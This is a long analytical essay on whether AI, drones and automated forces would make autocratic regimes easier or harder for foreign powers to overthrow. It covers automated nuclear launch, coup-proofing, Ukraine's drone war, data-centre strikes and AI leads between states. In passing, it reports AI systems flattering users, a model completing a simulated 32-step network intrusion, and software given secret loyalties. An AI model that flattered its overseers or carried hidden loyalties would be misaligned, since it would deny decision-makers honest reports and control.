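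Pimpale makes the strongest recent case that a disarming strike could become possible. He argues that arsenals have been safe more because countering them is too expensive than because it is physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold for the leading country. He illustrates this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker has the advantage, but the defender would have it if the interceptor cost only $100,000.

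His own figures do not quite support this. Cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 takes a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it only to $1 million, the same as the missile, and cheap decoys would then give the attacker the advantage again. He estimates the share of costs that goes to office work from the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. The remaining savings would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. He argues that this is possible, since a $100,000 navigation sensor may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components, but it is less certain than cheaper design.

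The disagreement is largely about time. Defenders have many countermeasures, but they take years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on America's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even small changes to a warhead usually take a decade. If AI progress outran such schedules, a state might be vulnerable for a few years. It would see a rival deploying thousands of new satellites and interceptors and have time to respond, but it might never know that better software for analyzing images the rival already collects had made its missile trucks easy to find.

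Leaders would still have to trust the technology. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon would believe it and risk his own country's cities on it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had the bomb, from 1945 to 1949. Analysts also disagree about whether destroying only part of an arsenal would be worth doing. Destroying 98% of 300 warheads would leave six. Most academic specialists think the prospect of losing six cities would deter any government, while American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile. A government that wanted only to free another country's people would be unlikely to accept such losses, or to begin by using nuclear weapons on that country, though one that expected to be attacked anyway might.

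### The danger of protecting the weapons

A state that fears for its arsenal can launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on low paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving very little time to decide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better AI intelligence would push all nuclear powers toward launching on warning and make them take ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Commanders can also delegate authority to fire or drive missile trucks faster, and both make an accident more likely.

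None of this requires AI that can actually disarm anyone. Karl Mueller argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could cause a war. People living under an automated regime would be in more danger, because their ruler's weapons would be more likely to go off by mistake, and outsiders would probably be no more able to remove him.

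### Machines that decide to launch

The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system called Perimetr, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. According to Long, this appealed to Soviet leaders because they had no clear succession and did not trust their generals. The United States could prepare for the death of its president with a clear line of succession and by delegating authority to commanders. Long suggests that a ruler with the Soviet leaders' problems today might want an AI copy of his judgement to succeed him.

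Perimetr still depended on the officer in the bunker. A fully automated system would remove him, which could make a ruler's threats more believable. An invader planning to overthrow a dictator can hope that he will lose his nerve or die before giving the order, or that his officers will refuse to carry it out. In 1945 Albert Speer and many local officials ignored Hitler's order to wreck Germany's industry. Officers told to destroy a foreign city for a ruler who has already lost might also disobey, knowing that retaliation would kill their families.

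Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more credible. In 2023 they gave 800 British adults a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would. Those who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide.

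Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with weaker wording, on about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament. All three studies gave some support to the idea, but the researchers describe the evidence as somewhat inconsistent. The results come from questionnaires, and participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would rarely be so sure. The scenario also concerned a threat made to keep conquered land. A threat to retaliate for one's own overthrow is already easier to believe, so automation may add less to its credibility.

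How much this extra credibility matters depends on how badly outsiders want the regime gone. In the earlier model of the decision to invade, V was the value of removing the regime, q the chance of nuclear retaliation and D the damage it would do. If there is a 50% chance that the ruler orders a launch, an 80% chance that the order gets through and a 50% chance that his officers obey, q is 20%. With V at 100 and D at 10,000, a q of just 1% was enough to prevent an invasion, so automation would change nothing. But if outsiders feared the regime enough to make V 5,000, they would invade, because they would expect to gain 4,500 and lose 2,040. An automated system that worked 80% of the time would raise q to 80% and the expected loss to 8,040, which would deter them.

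Automated retaliation would also protect a ruler against a raid like the one that seized Nicolás Maduro, since capturing him would not prevent the launch. It might make him calmer in a crisis, because he could wait to confirm a warning without fear of losing his chance to retaliate.

Accidents are the main drawback of automatic launch. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a computer error and did not pass it on as a real attack. An automatic system connected to those sensors might have launched. Long thinks AI could make early warning more accurate, but designers have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on, and hackers might set off or disable the system. A system that fired when it lost contact with the ruler would also need to distinguish a foreign raid from a power failure, a palace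 coup or a stroke.

A threat of automatic launch also deters only people who know about it, and the Soviet leadership kept Perimetr secret. North Korea made its threat public in September 2022 with a law requiring its forces to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the missiles. The United States and China have rejected letting AI make the launch decision, but as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out, nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of human control and no way of holding one another to one.

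## How automated armed forces would change the defence of a regime

Most dictators have no nuclear weapons, so an invader has to defeat only their ordinary armed forces, which have often fought badly. One reason is that a dictator wants an army that can stop a foreign enemy but cannot overthrow him, and these aims are at odds. Machines that never plotted against him would remove this tension and could make his country much harder to conquer. But they would need electricity, communications and software, which an invader could attack.

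### Why dictators weaken their own armies

In *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how coup-proofing changes four activities that almost every army carries out.

| Activity | Army organised to win wars | Army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By competence, shown in war or in exercises | By loyalty or family ties, and against officers who have proved good at fighting |
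| Training | Frequent and realistic, with large units | Rare and small, especially near the capital, sometimes without live ammunition |
| Command | Officers in the field decide a great deal under one clear chain of command | Headquarters decides almost everything, some units answer directly to the ruler, and commanders change posts often |
| Information | Units share it with each other and with political leaders | Officers may not confer, and they avoid reporting bad news |

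An officer who wins battles also wins the loyalty of his troops and could turn it against the ruler. An exercise gives plotters a pretext for moving tanks towards the capital. James Quinlivan argued earlier that rulers afraid of coups encourage technical skill, because skilled officers better understand how risky a coup is. Talmadge argues the opposite, and Iraq fits her account, since Saddam Hussein's fear of his own officers kept his army from training properly.

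Rulers take these precautions even with a dangerous enemy across the border, because a coup can succeed within hours, while protests, insurgencies and most wars leave them some time to respond. Talmadge expects the precautions to be strongest where political institutions are weak or the army has a history of coups. Her examples include Argentina's military rulers, who lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and the Soviet Union between 1937 and 1941. Stalin relaxed his controls after Germany invaded, and his army fought somewhat better. He had room to retreat while it improved, whereas Saddam lost Baghdad in under three weeks.

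Not every autocracy weakens its army to protect itself from coups. Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. A strong Communist Party ruled the North and had little reason to fear its officers, so it could organise its army to fight. In the South, generals had murdered a president in 1963, and his successors had good reason to worry about another plot.

Statistical research supports the idea that coup-proofing damages armies. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt 2011) compared how much each side in a battle had done to prevent coups, and found that the side with more coup-proofing fought worse. According to *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016), the study measured this by the number of attackers killed for each defender killed, which rose as the attacker's coup-proofing increased relative to the defender's.

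*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) studied whole wars instead of battles. It found that regimes that coup-proofed were substantially less likely to win, even after controlling for wealth, weapons and type of regime. It also avoided a mistake in earlier work, which had used recent coups to measure trouble between rulers and soldiers. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, but the United States faced little risk of one, while Iraq had taken steps to prevent one.

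These results are correlations, and countries where coups are likely may also have poor or divided armies for reasons that statistical controls miss. But the two studies agree even though they measure different outcomes, and the mechanism is visible in individual cases. Muammar Gaddafi promoted officers by tribe, moved them often and restricted joint training, and in 1987 his heavily armed troops lost to Chadian soldiers in pickup trucks.

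### How machines could end the trade-off

A ruler with obedient machines would not need these precautions against coups. He could adopt whichever software performed best in combat tests, hold large exercises beside his own palace, and let field units make decisions without waiting for headquarters. Units could share what they detected with each other, because none would use the information to plan a coup.

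A regime like North Vietnam's, which already trusted its officers, would gain little from this change, but a personal dictator who had crippled his army out of fear could gain a great deal. Most of the armies that collapsed quickly under foreign attack belonged to dictators of this kind. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, rulers who have weakened their armies often compensate by seeking alliances or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A ruler with a strong and loyal army would have less need of a nuclear programme, and so might avoid the attacks that such programmes have provoked.

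A ruler with automated forces might come to fear his engineers instead of his officers, since engineers could secretly program the machines to serve someone else. He would then have reasons to choose engineers for loyalty, stop teams from reading each other's code and approve every update himself. These precautions would leave more faults in the software. They would probably weaken his forces less than similar precautions weaken a human army, because a few thousand engineers are easier to watch than several hundred thousand armed men.

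Automation might not fix the shortage of honest reports either. Researchers have found that AI systems trained on people's approval tend to tell users what they want to hear. A dictator who rewarded flattering reports during training could be as badly informed as Saddam was.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

No state has automated its army, but the war in Ukraine gives some idea of how machines affect an invasion. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). In September, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, about 70%.

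The ministry checks each hit on video. Units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to overcount. Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026), citing the Kyiv Post, reports that a NATO official gave a similar total of about 50,000 Russians killed and wounded a month since September. That supports the total but not the drones' share of it.

Drones now inflict very heavy losses on attackers. Within a "kill zone" about 20 kilometres deep, operators can see and hit almost any vehicle, so Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia lost more soldiers in October than in any other month of the war, and lost 2,980 on 8 November alone. A NATO official said that Russia had lost 455,000 soldiers since the start of the year and recruited about 415,000,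 and that it was accepting higher losses for smaller advances. Russian drones threaten Ukrainian vehicles in the same way, which makes it hard for Ukraine to take land back.

A foreign army invading a regime with drones like those used in Ukraine could expect heavy losses. Such drones could easily have found and hit the American columns that drove to Baghdad in 2003. Neither Russia nor Ukraine controls the air above the front, though, and an invader that did could bomb the depots and factories that supply the drones. But American and Israeli aircraft did much the same in Iran in 2026, and attacks on shipping continued for months afterwards.

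Weather also affects drone defences. When Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November, Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). One day proves little, but the count fell by more than a third during an attack.

### The people behind the machines

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of its military, reported killing or wounding 50,289 Russians between September and November and losing 82 of their own soldiers, or about 600 Russian casualties for each of their own dead. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, put the average cost at $1,050 per casualty, UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports. The ratio leaves out losses among the Ukrainian infantry who held the line in front of the pilots, and it comes from a commander with an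 interest in a good result.

The drones still take a lot of human work. By the same figures, the branch flew 435,700 strike missions in those three months, nearly nine for each Russian casualty, though many of the missions targeted equipment. It flew another 274,850 to find targets.

Ground robots have spread even faster. They completed a record 31,398 missions in October, more than four times as many as in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Nearly all of these missions were for transport. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply runs or evacuations and only 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026.

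Robots sometimes fight. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. In July an unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reports that Russian soldiers have also surrendered to ground robots. An invader could not get an automated army to surrender in this way, because robots have no lives to save.

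Ukrainian officers describe their robots as aids to soldiers, not replacements. One company commander told News Anyway that robots handle the most dangerous parts of a mission while people supply judgement and control. The machines also wear out or break quickly. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to rescue one trapped soldier before a seventh made a 64-kilometre journey and brought him back.

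An army that loses machines at this rate depends on its factories. By August 2026 Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots that year, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). It had also contracted for 300% more drones than in 2025, Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports. Many of their parts come from China. A regime that could not make its own motors, batteries and chips would be vulnerable to blockade, as Japan was in 1945. Machines also need mechanics, and *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) advises other armies to buy communication links and repair capacity before they buy armed robots.

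Forces like Ukraine's therefore keep people out of danger but still need them. A dictator who copied these forces would still have to trust drone pilots, mechanics and factory workers. A few disloyal pilots might threaten him more than a disloyal infantry battalion would, since they could attack his palace from several kilometres away. He could program the drones not to fly over the capital, but then they could not defend it either. At this stage of automation, protecting himself from his own forces still weakens his defence against foreign ones.

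### Data centres and power supplies

Large AI systems run in data centres, warehouses full of computers that use as much electricity as a town. During the war of 2026 Iran showed that an attacker with fairly cheap weapons can reach them. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to the American cloud provider Amazon Web Services, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and striking near a third in Bahrain. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, Amazon said that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage.

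Amazon divides its computing in each region into separate "availability zones" so that one accident, such as a fire or a power cut, cannot stop them all, but an enemy can hit several zones on the same morning. The strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks and payment services across the region lost access to their systems, according to Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

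Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that they considered legitimate targets, and Amazon's services in the region suffered further outages after attacks in April and July. The United States hit a data centre in Iran. Mediafax's *Nu doar rafinăriile sunt bombardate*, which relays a CNN report, says that satellite images show serious damage at an Amazon site in Bahrain. Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but the images described do not show whether the site was beyond repair.

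Nobody outside the American government knows whether Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities affected military operations. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI system Claude, but they did not disclose any effect, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The strikes are good evidence that civilian data centres are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence that destroying such centres would stop an army.

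A regime that depended on AI would probably put its most important computers underground and keep backups elsewhere. Its robots could carry enough computing power to fight without a connection to the data centres. Surveillance would be harder to protect, because watching millions of people takes far more computing than steering a vehicle. An invader who bombed the data centres might disable the regime's surveillance sooner than its army. The population could then organise more freely, although it would still have to face the robots.

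An invader could attack the electricity supply, as coalition aircraft did in 1991 when they shut down most of Iraq's power stations within weeks. Soldiers can fight in the dark for months on stored food, but battery-powered robots need charging every few hours or days. Generators and fuel stocks would help the regime, but fuel can run out, as it did for the German army in 1945.

### Jamming, and how far to trust a machine alone

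Many drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which an enemy can jam. Both sides in Ukraine have responded by flying drones that trail a thin optical cable, which cannot be jammed, and by adding software that steers a drone for the last part of its flight. Cables snag and limit range, so they suit a front line better than the defence of a whole country.

A ruler has to decide what his machines should do when they lose contact with him. If they stop, an invader can halt them with jammers. If they continue, jamming achieves little, but the ruler can no longer recall them, correct a mistake or tell them that the war is over. Talmadge describes a similar choice between central and local command in human armies. A ruler who did not fully trust his software would have the machines stop, which would leave them vulnerable to jamming.

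### The same flaw in every machine

Human soldiers differ from each other, so no single trick works on all of them, but robots of one model run the same software and share its faults. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and each has a separate 10% chance of failing during a war. It will lose about 100, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If there is instead a 10% chance that the enemy finds and uses a flaw they all share, the average loss is still 100, but the army will lose either none of its robots or all 1,000.

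In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Hackers deliberately caused a similar failure about an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, in an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia. They disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian army relied on. Ukraine's forces found other means of communication and kept fighting, which suggests that such an attack matters most when the victim has no alternative.

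AI is making software easier to attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures this on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a system has to complete a long attack by itself. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No staff were responding to the intrusion, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended system. It is also weak evidence about military robots, whose software may have no connection to any public network. More capable models have come out since, and defenders can also use them to find and repair flaws before an enemy exploits them.

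A ruler could buy from several suppliers so that one flaw would not disable all his forces. Forethought also recommends this to governments, but to guard against coups. The table assumes that each supplier's software has a 10% chance of being compromised in a war, independently of the others.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that the whole army fails | Chance that at least part of it fails |
|---|---|---|
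| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Using several suppliers makes total failure very unlikely but partial failure more likely. A partial failure could be fatal for a dictator if the compromised part of the force turned against him. Robots from rival suppliers might also struggle to coordinate, like Saddam's separate armies. Suppliers often copy the same underlying code, so their failures would not be fully independent, and the protection against total failure would be weaker than the table suggests.

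### Gradual and sudden collapse

Iraq's al-Nida Division and the Taliban's army collapsed because their soldiers stopped fighting. Automation would remove this risk but add the risk of collapse from technical failure.

A technical collapse could be faster than mass desertion, but it would also be easier to reverse. Soldiers who desert rarely return, whereas nearly all the computers crashed by CrowdStrike's faulty update were working again within two weeks. An invader would therefore need troops ready to cross the border within hours or days of the cyberattack. The regime might also fix the flaw in a routine update before the invader used it.

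In the earlier model of the decision to invade, an invader who valued victory at 100 could expect to lose 10 against defenders who never desert. Suppose a successful cyberattack would raise his chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.95 and cut the cost of the war from 80 to 20, giving him an expected gain of 75. An invader who had to commit his troops before knowing whether the attack had worked would invade if he thought it had more than about a 12% chance of working.

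An attacker who could see the result of a cyberattack before invading could wait to learn whether it had stopped the regime's robots, and invade only if it had. Even a small chance of success might then make the cyberattack worth trying, as long as the regime could not retaliate heavily for a failed attempt. A disciplined automated army might deter such an attacker less than its strength on paper suggests.

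Automation would probably still make most regimes harder to conquer. Desertion has helped invaders in several wars, while no army has yet lost a war because its software failed. But no automated army has faced a capable enemy, and neither the ruler nor the invader could know in advance whether its robots shared a fatal flaw. A cautious ruler might keep some human soldiers and older weapons in reserve in case the machines stopped, but those soldiers could turn against him while the machines were down.

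## Unequal AI progress between states

An automated army would not desert, but an invader could use machines too. A foreign government's chance of overthrowing an automated regime would depend heavily on the number and quality of each side's machines. If the regime were well behind its rivals in AI, conquest would probably be easier than it is today. If the two sides were level, it would probably be harder, and if the regime were far ahead, it would be close to impossible.

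### What better machines are worth in battle

The best-known formula for weighing quality against numbers is the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Suppose two forces of A and B units can all see and shoot at each other. Each unit in the first force destroys α enemy units an hour, and each unit in the second destroys β. Their losses then follow two equations:

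dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The quantity αA² − βB² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so the side whose quality times the square of its numbers is larger destroys the other. Numbers are squared because an extra unit adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target.

To match an invader with 2,000 robots, a regime with 1,000 needs robots of four times the quality.

| Quality of a defending robot compared with an invading one | Defender's strength | Invader's strength | Result of a fight to the end |
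|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 million | 4 million | Invader wins with 1,732 robots left |
| 2 times | 2 million | 4 million | Invader wins with 1,414 left |
| 4 times | 4 million | 4 million | Both sides destroyed |
| 8 times | 8 million | 4 million | Defender wins with 707 left |

A fourfold advantage in quality is smaller than it sounds, because a robot has one if it hits twice as often and survives twice as many hits as its opponent.

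The result also changes if the invader cannot use all its robots at once. Suppose they have to cross a strait or a mountain pass in two waves of 1,000. Defenders with twice the quality would beat the first wave with 707 robots left, and those 707 would fight the second wave to a draw, so the terrain halves the quality the defenders need.

### Where the square law fails

Historians and analysts have mostly failed to find the square law in real battles. The usual exception is Iwo Jima, which American marines took from Japan in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a reanalysis in which the square law explained 99% of the variation in the daily data. But a linear law, under which strength rises in proportion to numbers, explained 90%, and a logarithmic law explained 94%, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one law.

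Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many versions of the equations fitted the daily losses in the 1943 tank battle of Kursk about equally well, and that none of the basic laws fitted them particularly well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reached a similar result for the German offensive of December 1944. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law. It calls the tests independent, but seven of them used data from Kursk, the Ardennes or both, so they provide fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence.

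One reason for the poor fit is that armies rarely fight all at once. *Lanchester combat models* points out that well-documented battles tend to be series of small, differing engagements. Kirkpatrick's *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (2021) found that in American Civil War battles the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of troops effectively engaged. He concludes that an army's size matters less than its ability to get its units into action.

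Robots might fit the law better than soldiers in one respect, since human units usually retreat or surrender long before the enemy has destroyed them. But machines may also have thresholds that the law leaves out. In the simulated drone battles of *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), when the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a certain point, the attacking swarm suddenly fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies only to that simulation's rules for how drones fly and shoot. If real drones behaved similarly, a small technical lead could make almost no difference or could decide a war, depending on whether it crossed such a threshold.

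### How long leads last

Training and running the best AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few countries have them. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. They had data on only a minority of the world's clusters, so the shares are rough. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Most other autocracies would have to buy or rent their computing power from abroad.

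AI could widen a lead by speeding up AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer who builds an AI system as good as a leading researcher and then runs thousands of copies. They suggest this might compress a decade of progress into a year. If the leader's research became ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be five years of progress behind, at today's pace, before it had the same tools.

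Research also depends on experiments, which need scarce computing power. If experiments take 60% of a project's time and AI makes only the remaining 40% ten times faster, the whole project runs about 1.6 times as fast. AI companies report that their models already write much of their code, but that does not show how much faster their research is going.

So far, rivals have been able to copy progress fairly quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. From January to late May 2026, the best open model on a given day was on average four months behind, counting back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months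 for January 2023 to October 2025.

These figures probably understate the lag. Developers of open models may tune them to public tests, and leading companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of the lag, 6–7 months for hacking ability and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

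Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so the lag between open models and the best models also roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States. A dictator without an AI industry could download a system roughly as good as the best one from half a year earlier, as long as companies kept publishing such models. He would still need chips to run it and factories to build robots.

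### Regimes behind their rivals

A regime that is months behind in software can be many years behind in the technology its army uses. In 1991 an American-led coalition routed Iraq's army in a ground war of 100 hours and lost only a few hundred soldiers in the whole campaign. Biddle argued in 1996 that this result also depended on Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, which superior technology let the coalition punish far more severely than an army with older equipment could have. Well-trained software might make fewer such mistakes, which would narrow the gap, but a rival with better AI would also be better at finding flaws in that software.

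A regime that is behind in AI could buy its machines from a stronger state. The supplier could then cut off spare parts and updates or plant a secret loyalty in the software, but it might also have reasons to protect the ruler from everyone else.

Nuclear weapons could make up for almost any other weakness. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with a massive economic and military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, though a small arsenal would give less protection. Regimes without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector would be the easiest for a foreign army to overthrow, if a government wanted to.

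### When invaders risk fewer lives

Governments find wars harder to sustain as their own soldiers die. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the Korean and Vietnam wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold. Machines that did most of the fighting would weaken this pressure.

There are already signs that governments can use force more easily when their own soldiers face less risk. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that a law limiting undeclared wars to 60 days did not apply to the bombing of Libya, partly because American forces there faced little risk. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in survey experiments that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one that put soldiers in danger. Survey answers are weak evidence about a long war, but these are consistent with the Libya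 example.

In the earlier model of the decision to invade, a government that could contain a regime stayed out because it expected to gain only 36 from invading and to lose 40. Suppose half of that loss was political damage from soldiers' deaths, and machines cut that half by nine-tenths. The expected loss would fall to 22, and the government would invade. A rescue would also be easier to justify. In the example of a murderous regime, outsiders had to give its subjects at least a fortieth of the weight they gave their own citizens. With the smaller loss, a 225th would be enough.

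Voters would still notice other costs, such as the higher oil prices that followed the attack on Iran. The attacker would also have to pay for its machine army, and the regime's own machines could make victory expensive. But voters object less to higher prices and taxes than to soldiers' deaths, and a government that could win quickly might not face those objections until the war was over.

Machine armies would remove even more of the restraint on dictators. Russia announced a partial mobilisation in September 2022, after which hundreds of thousands of people left the country. It has since recruited mainly by offering volunteers large payments. A ruler with robot soldiers would not need volunteers or have to fear that the survivors of a failed campaign might turn on him.

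Invasions could become more common without becoming more likely to free anyone. The public in a free country would restrain its government less than it does now, and autocracies would be the least restrained. An automated regime that fell behind might lose its independence to a stronger automated regime.

### Regimes level with their rivals

If the regime and its enemies had machines of equal quality, the invader would need to use more of them, because it would be attacking across a border that the defender had prepared. Drones in Ukraine have inflicted heavy losses in such attacks. The defending machines would also not desert. Conquest would therefore be harder than it was for the armies that overthrew Idi Amin or Saddam Hussein.

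Several states that are each level with the regime might still outnumber it together. By the square law, an alliance of three states, each with forces equal to the regime's, would have nine times its strength if all of them could fight at once. The Allies had such an advantage over Germany in 1945. But every member would have to join the war, and each would have a reason to leave the fighting to the others.

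Governments might also misjudge how their AI progress compares. In the same RAND collection, Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence, when rivals cannot tell how advanced the others are. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that competitors who hurry neglect safety and security. A war started by misjudgement could end a regime that neither side had expected to fall, or show that a regime its enemies thought weak could not be beaten.

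### Regimes ahead of their rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. No outsider could remove an automated regime that gained one. The essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argues that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would give such a military advantage. It warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control their own people.

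Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which presents its conclusions as tentative, describes a route that needs no war. In recent history, countries at the economic frontier have grown at roughly constant rates, so a large economy keeps its lead over a smaller one without extending it. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger:

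Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output, t is time in years and k sets the speed. The table shows two countries that do not trade, with starting outputs of 60 and 40. The larger one initially grows at 10% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
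| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. It is unclear whether they would do so before the larger country became dominant.

Trade weakens the argument, since countries that trade extensively grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To prevent this, a country or alliance would need to produce more than half of the world's output. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

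Copying is the more serious difficulty. Poorer countries have often grown quickly by adopting what others had invented, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign factories. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in existing German plants, so the new machines end up in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort and reduce the leading country's own income. Forethought thinks such an effort would most likely come from allies extending today's chip controls, or from a small group that had seized power and had obedient AI systems running the government and the economy. An automated autocracy could be better than a democracy at keeping a lead, because its companies could not defy it.

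AI might also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that few people would be left to spy or leak once AI systems did the research. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The argument also requires the leading state to keep hackers out, and the commenter gives no evidence that it could.

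Sceptics think a lead in AI would turn into military power much more slowly. The United States chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, but the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) conclude that the American military might also need to change important parts of how it traditionally operates to exploit AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions the lasting gains went to countries that spread a new technology widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that led in inventing it. RAND researchers similarly suggest that states that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding accidents and disruption.

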